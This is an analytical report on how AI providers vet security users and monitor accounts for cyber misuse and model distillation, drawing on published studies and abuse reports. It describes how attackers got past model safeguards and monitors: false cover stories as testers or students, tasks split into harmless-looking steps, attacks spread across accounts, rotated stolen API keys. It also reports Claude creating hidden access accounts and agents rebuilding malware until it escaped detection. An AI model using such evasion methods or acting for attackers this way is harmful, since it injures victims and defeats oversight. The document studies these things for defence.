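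The more a programme loosens safeguards, the more accurately it has to select users. If every attacker sent Astra the same number of proof-of-concept requests, and the completion rates matched those in OpenAI's test, Astra would complete 2.4% of requests from attackers on ordinary accounts and 92% from those with Blue access. If only 1 attacker in 37 obtained Blue access, Astra would complete twice as many attackers' requests in total as it would with no vetted programme. For the advanced requests, where GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%, 1 attacker in 62 would be enough to double the total. The comparison overstates the harm if approved attackers could have got the same help from another company's model, and it leaves out what defenders gain.

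How much vetting helps also depends on which attackers apply. Suppose a provider's checks approve 90% of legitimate applicants and 10% of malicious ones. Approval then divides the odds that a person is malicious by nine. But suppose half of the malicious applicants are working security professionals, whom the checks approve as often as legitimate ones. The approval rate for malicious applicants then rises to 50%, and approval reduces the odds by less than half. Goldberg and Martin, the security workers who carried out ransomware attacks, would have been among those professionals.

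Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's page about its programme reports how many applicants the company has rejected or how many members it has removed. Those numbers would be useful but ambiguous. A high rejection rate may mean that the checks catch impostors or that they turn away honest people with poor paperwork. Removals may be rare because members behave well or because nobody has noticed the ones who don't.

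A provider could measure part of the error rate directly by hiring people to apply with false documents and counting how many it approves. It could also ask a random sample of approved members to show the contracts for work they had already done. But the false-document test would miss a malicious applicant whose identity and job are genuine, and the contract check would miss an insider who shows a real contract and doesn't disclose their other activity.

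### Forged and borrowed identities

An impostor could try to pass an identity check with a forged document and a generated face for the selfie. Anthropic requires the physical document instead of a photocopy, and may ask the applicant to take a live selfie on a phone. For organisations, the applicant must hold an administrative role in the account, normally with an email address at the organisation's domain, and the name on the evidence must match the organisation's name. A forger would have to make all these details agree with public records.

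Using a real identity may be easier than forging one. A person might lend his passport and his face for money, or a criminal might register a genuine company and wait. Inspecting the documents more closely wouldn't help, because they would be accurate. Checks on past work are more useful, since a new company has no accreditation or old clients. But these checks apply only to Anthropic's higher tiers, and an individual applying for Defense Access only has to describe the work.

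Rejected applicants can apply to Anthropic again after seven days. This is fair to someone who sent the wrong document, but it also gives an impostor more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give the impostor a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider can prevent most of this increase by comparing new applications with rejected ones, unless the impostor can invent a new identity each time.

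### Insiders

When an organisation joins, the provider doesn't necessarily check everyone who will use the model. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person applying, and an administrator then adds colleagues. If only 1 in 1,000 users is malicious, the chance of including at least one is about 2.5% for a team of 25, about 7% for a team of 75, and about 63% for a group of 1,000 with Defense Access.

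This is a good reason for the seat limits in the higher tiers. Organisations can add only people who belong to the team named in the application, and every administrator counts towards the limit. An organisation that manages Claude through Anthropic's developer console loses access in all its workspaces while it is over the limit. But the limits don't restrict how much work each person can do, and one employee can direct AI agents to do what would once have taken a whole team.

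Organisations in the two higher tiers also have to attest that they carry out background checks. A criminal records check can find past convictions, but it misses people who have not yet committed a crime or have never been caught. OpenAI relies on legal attestations and monitoring as well as identity, and Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. An insider may be less willing to misuse the model if he knows that the provider has his real name and a record of his requests. Monitoring matters more than vetting against someone who passed every check honestly and later decided to misuse the model.

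### Stolen accounts

Approval makes an account worth stealing, because a criminal who can't pass the checks can take it over, and the provider will then treat his requests as coming from a trusted defender. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats for Astra. Publishing members' names may also help criminals choose targets, although they would probably have thought of security companies anyway.

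Both providers have responded by tightening their login rules. OpenAI required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on extra account security from 1 June, and all individual accounts in Daybreak to use hardware security keys from 1 September. A hardware key is a small device that works only with the genuine website, so a criminal who steals a password through a fake login page still can't get in without the device. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists this kind of deception. On Astra, an individual who doesn't turn on the extra security gets only ordinary access.

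Software usually connects to a model differently, with an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account. Anyone who copies the key can use it from anywhere, and programmers often leave keys in files by mistake. Anthropic requires members with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in that week will keep working for three and a half days on average.

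That is still plenty of time for someone with a fast model. In one OpenAI test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys in Defense Access and will require phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic also recommends that a program prove where it is running and receive a temporary credential, so nobody has to store a permanent key.

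An attacker who controls an employee's computer may not need a password or key, because he can use the session the employee has already opened. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in the two higher tiers to use devices they control and to restrict outgoing network connections. Specialized Access also requires malware protection on those devices.

Some of these rules are stronger than others because the provider can enforce them itself. Anthropic's developer console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings, including those for API keys, meet the requirements. But background checks and outgoing network controls take place inside the customer's organisation, so Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that they exist. This attestation is more credible than an anonymous user's claim because it comes from an identified company with something to lose, but it doesn't prove that the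 checks and controls are in place.

### People who can't get in

Stricter checks exclude more honest defenders. Anthropic's rule that only organisations can get help with exploit development shuts out independent researchers, however good their record. OpenAI accepts individuals in both Daybreak tiers, which suits freelance researchers better but leaves OpenAI with less outside evidence about each of them, because someone who works alone has no employer to check references and notice odd behaviour.

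Small firms face a heavier burden than large ones. An established testing firm may need only one accreditation to show its experience, while a small firm without one has to produce several documents, and can't meet the requirements that way if it is less than a year old. The security rules also cost more per person at a firm with three employees than at a bank, which probably already has background checks and company-controlled devices. A testing firm also needs separate approval before it can use the programme for client work.

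Country rules exclude people who may have done nothing suspicious. OpenAI says it is taking further steps to limit access in "high-risk jurisdictions". This has some basis, because attackers who work for a government may be more common in some countries than in others. But suppose 1 in 100 applicants from a high-risk country is malicious, compared with 1 in 1,000 on average. A complete ban would still turn away 99 legitimate applicants for each malicious one. A government's hackers could also avoid the ban by setting up a front company abroad, but a hospital can't move to another country to get a better security tool.

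Applicants can have trouble with paperwork even when no rule excludes them. VOVE ID warns that an identity service that handles 40 types of document may still fail on a Moroccan or Emirati identity card. VOVE ID sells a service that covers more documents, so it has an interest in saying this, but a provider with customers worldwide would certainly meet the problem. Specialized Access also requires a review involving the US government, which could be an obstacle for an electricity company outside the United States.

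The providers first answer that most defenders don't need vetted access. Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. That may be true of routine work, but Saebo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly half their requests to find and explain a flaw. A defender who can't get a flaw explained will have trouble deciding how urgently to fix it.

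A second approach is to share a powerful model's results without giving people direct access to it. Since August, customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans have been able to scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws, with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build similar products, which could reach hospitals and utilities that would never apply to the programme. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

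This approach reduces the need to judge each user but doesn't remove it. An attacker could also use a list of unknown flaws, writing the exploits himself or with another model. Anthropic describes the scanner as a tool for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account, and a flaw in the copy also exists on every server that runs the original. The suggested fixes may be less useful to an attacker than to a defender, but they also show where the flaws are.

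## What an account's behaviour over time reveals

A provider can keep watching an account after vetting it. A long record can show things that no single request does, because the harm in a task often comes from how its steps fit together. Checking which version of a program a server runs and looking up that version's known flaws are both routine maintenance, but an intruder might do both for 200 unrelated companies in one night to choose victims. OpenAI warns in its threat model for Astra that a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful workflow.

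A penetration tester's account history contains many of the same steps as an attacker's, in the same order, so the history alone can't establish whether the system's owner agreed to them.

### Turning events into a judgement

A busy account can produce more text in a week than a reviewer could read, so the provider has to summarise it. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a method that Anthropic developed after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries into an overview that helps a human reviewer decide what to examine. One use is detecting click fraud. A request to click a button on a website could be a test of the site or one of thousands of fake clicks that cheat an advertiser, and a reviewer is likely to be able to tell which only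 from the overview.

Each round of summarising can also lose important details. Hu found that models shortening a note often dropped the words that marked a claim as unverified. A summary could similarly drop the one message in which a tester named her client and the dates of the test.

Providers also score an account's risk over time. When an account reaches a set risk level in OpenAI's monitoring systems, it may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent and escalation towards harm, which in cybersecurity can include repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for flaws on a large scale. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* similarly describes investigating patterns of violations before acting against an account.

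OpenAI has another safeguard, called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message typically doesn't reveal the user's intent. In September, OpenAI reported that it had also improved how its cyber safeguards handle context from several conversations, but it gave no error rates for the change.

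Carrying signals forward can make an early mistake worse. Suppose a model wrongly refuses a defender, and she rewords the request and tries four more times. Her account now shows five attempts at something forbidden. Starting a new conversation would let her escape the effect of earlier refusals that Yang and colleagues found, but it wouldn't clear her account's record. OpenAI acknowledges that enforcement against accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain" and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

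### Grouping similar conversations

Other methods start from the activity instead of the account. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without exposing individual users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, explains the steps. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards those with too few chats (the minimum might be 50) or too few users. Another model then grades each cluster's summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

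A system that groups similar chats while protecting users' privacy can reveal patterns that no single chat shows. If 5,000 chats ask for slightly different reviews of the same product, they form a conspicuous cluster, although each one could be ordinary marketing work. But if an attacker has only ten chats and they resemble nobody else's, they fall below the minimum cluster size and don't appear in the results. The privacy steps also make it hard to trace a cluster back to its users, so a provider that wants to act against accounts needs a separate system that records which account each chat came from.

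### Monitors that remember earlier requests

In 2025, researchers began to evaluate monitors that remember earlier requests. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues tested whether a monitor could recognise a harmful task from a series of harmless-looking requests. Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains harmful tasks split into such requests, and people checked the splits. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) report in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that the DecomposedHarm tasks became harder to recognise when unrelated harmless requests appeared among the requests that made up the task.

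Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test around questions that are dangerous and difficult. (An earlier version was titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) They generated 4,800 candidates and kept those that cautious models refused, strong permissive models could answer and weak models got wrong. Only 50 biology questions passed, along with some on cybersecurity. They then checked whether a detector could distinguish fragments of these questions from fragments of questions that leading models answer freely.

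The measure was AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a small model made for safety checks, scored 0.60 when it judged one fragment at a time. Training it on similar fragments raised its score to 0.76.

Next they judged users instead of prompts. Each user had sent between 10 and 400 prompts, and the monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious-looking ones and had a model read them together. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so a more capable model seems to make better use of the history. The overhead is small, since the provider stores a few prompts per user and runs one more check on each new request.

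A monitor that keeps an account's most suspicious prompts works better than one that keeps the most recent, because ordinary requests can't displace older suspicious ones. But even this monitor produced many more false positives when harmful prompts made up only a small share of a malicious user's activity.

Such a memory may also be unfair to busy users. If 2% of a legitimate security worker's prompts look alarming, the monitor's memory contains two of them after 100 prompts. After 1,500, all 30 places could hold alarming prompts, although her behaviour hasn't changed. In Wald's test, described earlier, her innocent sessions would have lowered her total, but this monitor discards most of them.

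Like SecureBio's test, this one labels content rather than people, so it measures whether a monitor can recognise a forbidden subject in pieces.

### Catching misuse at the right time

Pramod and colleagues extended this work to AI agents. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts and tested 17 monitor configurations. To make some of the transcripts, they took 582 harmful and 583 harmless series of requests from DecomposedHarm and had the model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and simulate its tools. The table gives results for four monitors on those series and on versions with harmless requests mixed in, with false positives limited to 10%. Each column uses the threshold that gives the best result within that limit. A flag is on time if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the moment it achieves the harmful goal.

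| What the monitor judges | Harmful cases caught | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, with no history | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Relevant extracts from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Adding history raised recall from 78% to as much as 96%, but even the best monitor gave its first flag on time in only half the harmful cases. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Of 21 early flags the researchers inspected, one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

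When a monitor flags an attacker early, the only evidence is of preparation, and a hired tester prepares in much the same way. A provider might still welcome the warning, but a test that counts the flag as a success credits the monitor with a conclusion that the evidence didn't yet support.

The 10% limit on false positives is also far too high for judging accounts. Recall of 95.6% at that rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. If 1 in 1,000 users is malicious, a flagged user has about a 1% chance of being malicious. A provider could use such a monitor to choose cases for closer review but not to ban people.

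Pramod and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent refuses. They copied harmful transcripts up to the first harmful step, then had the agent refuse to take it. With most models, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. They counted these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But the user had still asked for something harmful, so the flag could correctly identify a malicious user.

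In a prompt injection attack, someone other than the user plants the malicious instruction. A monitor that judged the agent's current action in context detected these cases with an AUC of 0.985, while one that judged the whole conversation scored 0.521, close to guessing. Judging actions is the better way to stop the harm, but it doesn't show who caused it. A provider that added every harmful action to the account's record would blame users for instructions that someone else planted.

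### Attacks spread across accounts

All of these monitors depend on having the relevant history in one place. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that their good results come from tests in which the monitor could see the whole history. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of scattering that history. At modest false-positive rates, a monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation, but only about 20% of attacks split across accounts.

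Their alternative is to look for weak signs of an attack across many accounts as requests arrive. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and uses it to find the most similar cluster of earlier activity. If a cluster accumulates enough suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reviews the related transcripts together to determine whether they belong to one attack. A single request that seems suspicious, but not enough to refuse, can also trigger this review.

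The researchers hid 50 attacks among harmless conversations, most of which involved people using AI agents to write software or browse the web. They counted an attack as caught if at least one of its requests was blocked.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
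| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that worked across accounts also caught attacks about 30% earlier. It added almost no delay to about 99% of the traffic, because the language model rarely had to read several transcripts together. Its advantage over the ordinary monitor shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew very large.

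Wrongful blocks are a problem even when harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by only 100 to 1. The researchers give the example of 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. Blocking 1.47% of the harmless conversations would mean about 400 wrongful blocks, so most blocks would fall on legitimate users even if the monitor stopped all 272 harmful conversations. Attacks may be much rarer than that among a provider's real users.

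The false-positive rate could be higher for security workers, because the harmless traffic in the study consisted of coding and web tasks. If 30 students on a security course used a model to solve the same practice challenge, their accounts would produce closely related hacking requests, which is what the monitor looks for. The researchers classed such challenges as forbidden, but they say they did so to make testing possible and don't claim that models should refuse them.

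Six testers who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to beat it, making more than 100,000 attempts. They found that related activity could end up in separate clusters, and that ambiguous examples could stay in the monitor's memory too long and cause false positives. In response, the researchers made the monitor check several related clusters for each request and pass only the most suspicious examples to the language model. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

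### Scoring 832 banned accounts

These experiments all used invented attackers. The largest published study of real ones is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used a summary of each account's activity to identify the attack techniques it had used, then matched these to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of such techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

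Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, attempts to avoid detection, and outside intelligence |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and whether the user reached it through a tool that can automate the work |
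| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, judged by classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead because they want to notice cases where some factors are absent. They imagine a beginner experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread from machine to machine. The beginner means no harm, but the provider would still want to know about the exploit.

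That is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but it means a high score isn't evidence of malice. An account with no threat points could still score 65. A hired tester could also earn some threat points, because she is skilled and her job may include avoiding detection.

Within this group, some of the traits that investigators usually rely on were only weakly related to risk. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total to avoid comparing it with itself, and the number of different techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Each trait therefore accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The account behind GTG-1002, an espionage operation in which Claude carried out much of the attack, scored 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

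The strongest marker was lateral movement, going from one machine to others inside a network after breaking in. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring itself, since the study lists lateral movement among its most heavily weighted activities.

The study can't show whether any of these traits distinguishes attackers from defenders, because Anthropic had banned every account in it. Penetration testers also move laterally through networks, to show a client how far an intruder could get. A provider would need to know how often legitimate users ask for help with lateral movement before treating it as evidence of malice.

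Suppose 1 in 1,000 legitimate users asks for help with lateral movement. Among the banned accounts, 54 out of 832 did, or 6.5%, which would give a likelihood ratio of 65. If 1 in 1,000 users is malicious, someone who asks for this help would have about a 6% chance of being malicious. But if the provider is looking only at professional testers, 30% of whom ask for it, the ratio would be about 0.2, and asking would be evidence in the user's favour. In both cases, a rule that flagged only requests for help with lateral movement would miss more than nine in ten attackers like those in the study.

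Selecting only banned accounts may also distort the correlations. Anthropic probably noticed beginners only when they stated bad intentions openly, but it might have noticed skilled attackers from their work. Skill and clear intent could then appear unrelated among the banned accounts even if both increase risk among users in general. The accounts aren't a random sample of banned users either, because the researchers kept only those with enough detail to identify techniques.

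The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for riskier work, but accept that improved detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic could supply the missing comparison by scoring a sample of approved members of its Cyber Verification Program, whose data it normally keeps. If they scored as high as the banned accounts, the score couldn't distinguish the two groups, however well it ranks attackers. The result would matter because Anthropic is already expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores.

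### Thousands of accounts acting together

Account data reveals more when someone is copying a model. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, and companies often do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic calls it illicit when an outside organisation does it secretly, without permission and on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

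Individual requests could look ordinary. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with real data and complete reasoning, which any business might ask for. The malicious use was recognizable because variations of that prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

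A single account's activity can look ordinary too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns in enough detail to estimate how active each account was.

| Company accused | Accounts | Requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | One day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
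| Moonshot, in one episode | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

An office worker could easily send six requests in a morning. In Moonshot's case, the requests did come from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, were getting answers from Claude, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These users didn't know they were part of a copying campaign, so no check on the text could have identified them as part of one.

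Anthropic looked for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared network addresses and request metadata, the technical information sent with a prompt. In some cases, other companies had noticed the same activity on their services. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch would be weak evidence without the other links.

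Some links to banned accounts are much stronger evidence of fraud than others. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts is fraudulent, and half of the fraudulent accounts share a network address with an account the provider has banned. Suppose 1% of legitimate accounts also do, because offices, universities and privacy services put many people behind one address. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and an account with that link has about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If instead the link is a shared payment card, found in 20% of fraudulent accounts but only 1 in 10,000 legitimate ones, the likelihood ratio is 2,000 and the chance of fraud is about 67%.

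Even when two accounts share a payment card, they may belong to different people. The networks that sell access to Claude often use stolen cards and API keys, so the legitimate account linked to a fraudulent one may belong to the victim of the theft.

Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop such networks, because they create new ones. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. But some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because all three used the same resellers. Accounts that share a network may therefore have only a supplier in common. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests.

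These patterns reveal copying more clearly than account history reveals an intruder. Copying a model takes a huge number of answers, so a company that sends fewer requests to avoid attention also gets less to train on. An intruder may need only a few sessions. Legitimate businesses also send repetitive requests in bulk, but they have no obvious reason to spread them over thousands of accounts with false names. Anthropic also knows whether it gave permission to copy its own model, whereas permission for a penetration test comes from someone the provider may never hear from.

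Anthropic's claims still need some caution, because it is accusing its competitors and its February report gives no false-positive rate. Recognising a campaign also may not stop it quickly. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 that it attributed to Alibaba.

Links between accounts can also reveal that several people are using one account. Anthropic investigated an account that had helped write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Someone had created the account with a randomly generated email address, and its operator had logged in through proxies (intermediary computers that hide a user's location) that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.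 One of them had worked on the grant application for about an hour. A risk score for the account would have averaged the behaviour of all these customers.

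## What the providers' abuse reports show about detection

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about people who have used AI models for crime, espionage and propaganda. The reports describe real operations, and some include what the attackers claimed to be, how long they had been active and what gave them away. Comparing each attacker with a legitimate customer who might have sent the same requests is useful because a warning sign that both would produce can't tell them apart.

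### Spies who claimed to be testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage group, GTG-1002, using Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to the Chinese state. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

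The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't specify whether that refers to the number of requests, the number of days or the repetition of certain steps. It also gives no start date, so the delay before detection is unknown, though it was long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

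The group behaved in many ways like a real penetration-testing firm. It relied mostly on open-source testing tools, kept written records of its findings, and required a person to approve each move from looking for flaws to exploiting them. At its peak, it carried out several operations a second, which is faster than any human could work, but a commercial automated penetration-testing service could match that speed.

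Claude's actions after breaking in were better evidence. It sorted stolen data by intelligence value and, in one example, created a hidden account to get back in. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams. A tester might copy a few records to prove she had reached them, but she has little reason to search a client's files for secrets. But this evidence appeared only after the victim had lost control of its data. The list of targets was available earlier, since Claude was connecting to their systems, and a call to any of them could have exposed the cover story.

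Anthropic spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation, and banned accounts as it identified them. Some of the group's accounts may therefore have stayed active for days after detection.

### Malware that AI agents rebuilt

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a more automated operation, GTG-20006, and says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, changed and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection.

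It isn't clear how long this operation ran before Anthropic stopped it. Anthropic disrupted all the operations in its report between December 2025 and August 2026, but it gives no date for this group's first activity or for the ban. The operation lasted at least the several days that the group spent studying one stolen drone system, and the amount of other work suggests it lasted much longer. Microsoft publicly described one of the group's methods in July 2026, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it had found the accounts by then or whether Microsoft's work helped.

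Anthropic also doesn't report a cover story for this group or explain how it detected them. The closest legitimate user would be a tester who modifies a tool until a client's antivirus software misses it, to see whether the client's staff would notice the intrusion another way. Antivirus companies do similar work to test their own products. A single session of rebuilding a program that antivirus software had detected could come from a malicious user, a tester or an antivirus company.

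The difference was that the group put the finished program on servers for use in live operations and had AI run commands on victims' machines. In that respect, an attacker who delegates the whole operation to a model is easier to judge than one who asks only for code, because the model's own actions reveal the targets.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

An attacker who steals a legitimate customer's account doesn't need to pose as a tester. Anthropic's report covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. During some intrusions, they stole the victims' API keys for AI services, and they used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

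In this case, the legitimate user was the key's owner, a real company with a history of using Claude. An identity check would have cleared the company without revealing the thief. A sudden change in the account's behaviour would have been better evidence, but many employees and programs may share one key, so a large change in one person's work can barely affect the total.

In spring 2026, another attacker, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. He rotated among the keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' traffic. He got inside at least 14 of his 42 targets.

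Three weeks is a long time for an attacker to have a stolen key. In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A seven-day limit, like the one Anthropic sets on keys for Defense Access, would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the thief could also steal the replacement key. Anthropic doesn't report who noticed the theft. The key's owner may have been the most able to notice it, since it would know which work was its own.

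### The same person as researcher and extortionist

One of the suspected ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic reports the claim but doesn't say that the companies confirmed it. If it is true, each company had an accurate record of him as a researcher who had helped it.

Any vetting programme that looks at past work would count such a record in his favour. The record shows that he found a flaw and reported it, but it doesn't show the flaws he kept for himself. Building it also cost him nothing, since he would have earned $7,000 from the two companies in the process.

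A provider that watched him work might not have done much better, at least until he started taking data or writing to the company to demand money.

Anthropic's account of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group, includes a similar mixture of malicious and legitimate-looking work. In some sessions, the group targeted about fifty organisations. In others, it found previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. Two of its operators were undergraduates in computer and communication engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. A provider that saw only the product research would have seen capable students experimenting on equipment they controlled, for which they needed no one's permission.

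### Cover stories in real operations

An earlier attacker had used a story similar to GTG-1002's about defensive tests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist, GTG-2002, who used Claude Code in attacks that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. He claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. He wrote this claim into a file of standing instructions that Claude Code used in every session, so he did not have to repeat it.

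His other writing contradicted his claim to be a tester. Anthropic published simulated versions of his files, and one summary of his aims includes making money from his access and setting up anonymous channels for extortion. No client would ask a tester for either. The claim alone was consistent with honest work, but a provider that compared it with the rest of the account would have had strong evidence against it.

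*AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a post by a member of Google's threat intelligence team, reports that some attackers also posed as students in a capture-the-flag competition when using AI models. Entrants in these competitions solve hacking puzzles on systems built for the purpose. The post introduces Google Threat Intelligence Group's report *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 5 November 2025.

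This story is convenient because a real entrant does need exploits, and the organisers have already given everyone permission to attack the puzzles. It may also work, since GPT-5.6 Terra refused far fewer risky requests when Saebo and colleagues told it that a user had a lab assignment. But many honest students would introduce themselves the same way, including those whose prompts Scale AI studied. A provider could check the story against the target, because a competition puzzle shouldn't involve a real company's mail server, but not if the user asks only for code and doesn't name the target.

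Some of the people who work for an influence operation can be honest. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI published on 8 October. Russian operatives had set up a false research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America to do research for it. OpenAI thinks these employees did the work in good faith, without knowing who was behind it. If one of them had applied to a provider for access, checks on her name, job and intentions could all have found nothing wrong.

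Operators can also use real people's names without employing them. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on accounts that promoted a think tank while hiding their location. Some researchers linked to the think tank say the affiliation was false. A provider that looked up those researchers would have found real people, but would have had to ask them whether they worked there.

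### What gave the actors away

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that writes the company's reports, lists four ways the company finds misuse: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The case studies often omit which of these first identified the misuse. The table groups the cases by what the provider says about how they were found.

| Stated source of detection | Cases | Reported by |
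|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocked a request | A grant application for high-risk research on the chikungunya virus | Anthropic |
| Sustained activity "triggered detection" | GTG-1002 | Anthropic |
| A "scaled cyber abuse detection process" | ScopeCreep malware | OpenAI |
| "Internal detections" | A Malaysian election-manipulation platform, and accounts producing Russian state media | Anthropic |
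| Internal investigations | Five influence operations and four weapons projects | Anthropic |
| Outside tip | Russian propaganda at a Central African radio station, and fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Anthropic |
| Public reporting and shared intelligence | North Korean IT workers | Anthropic |
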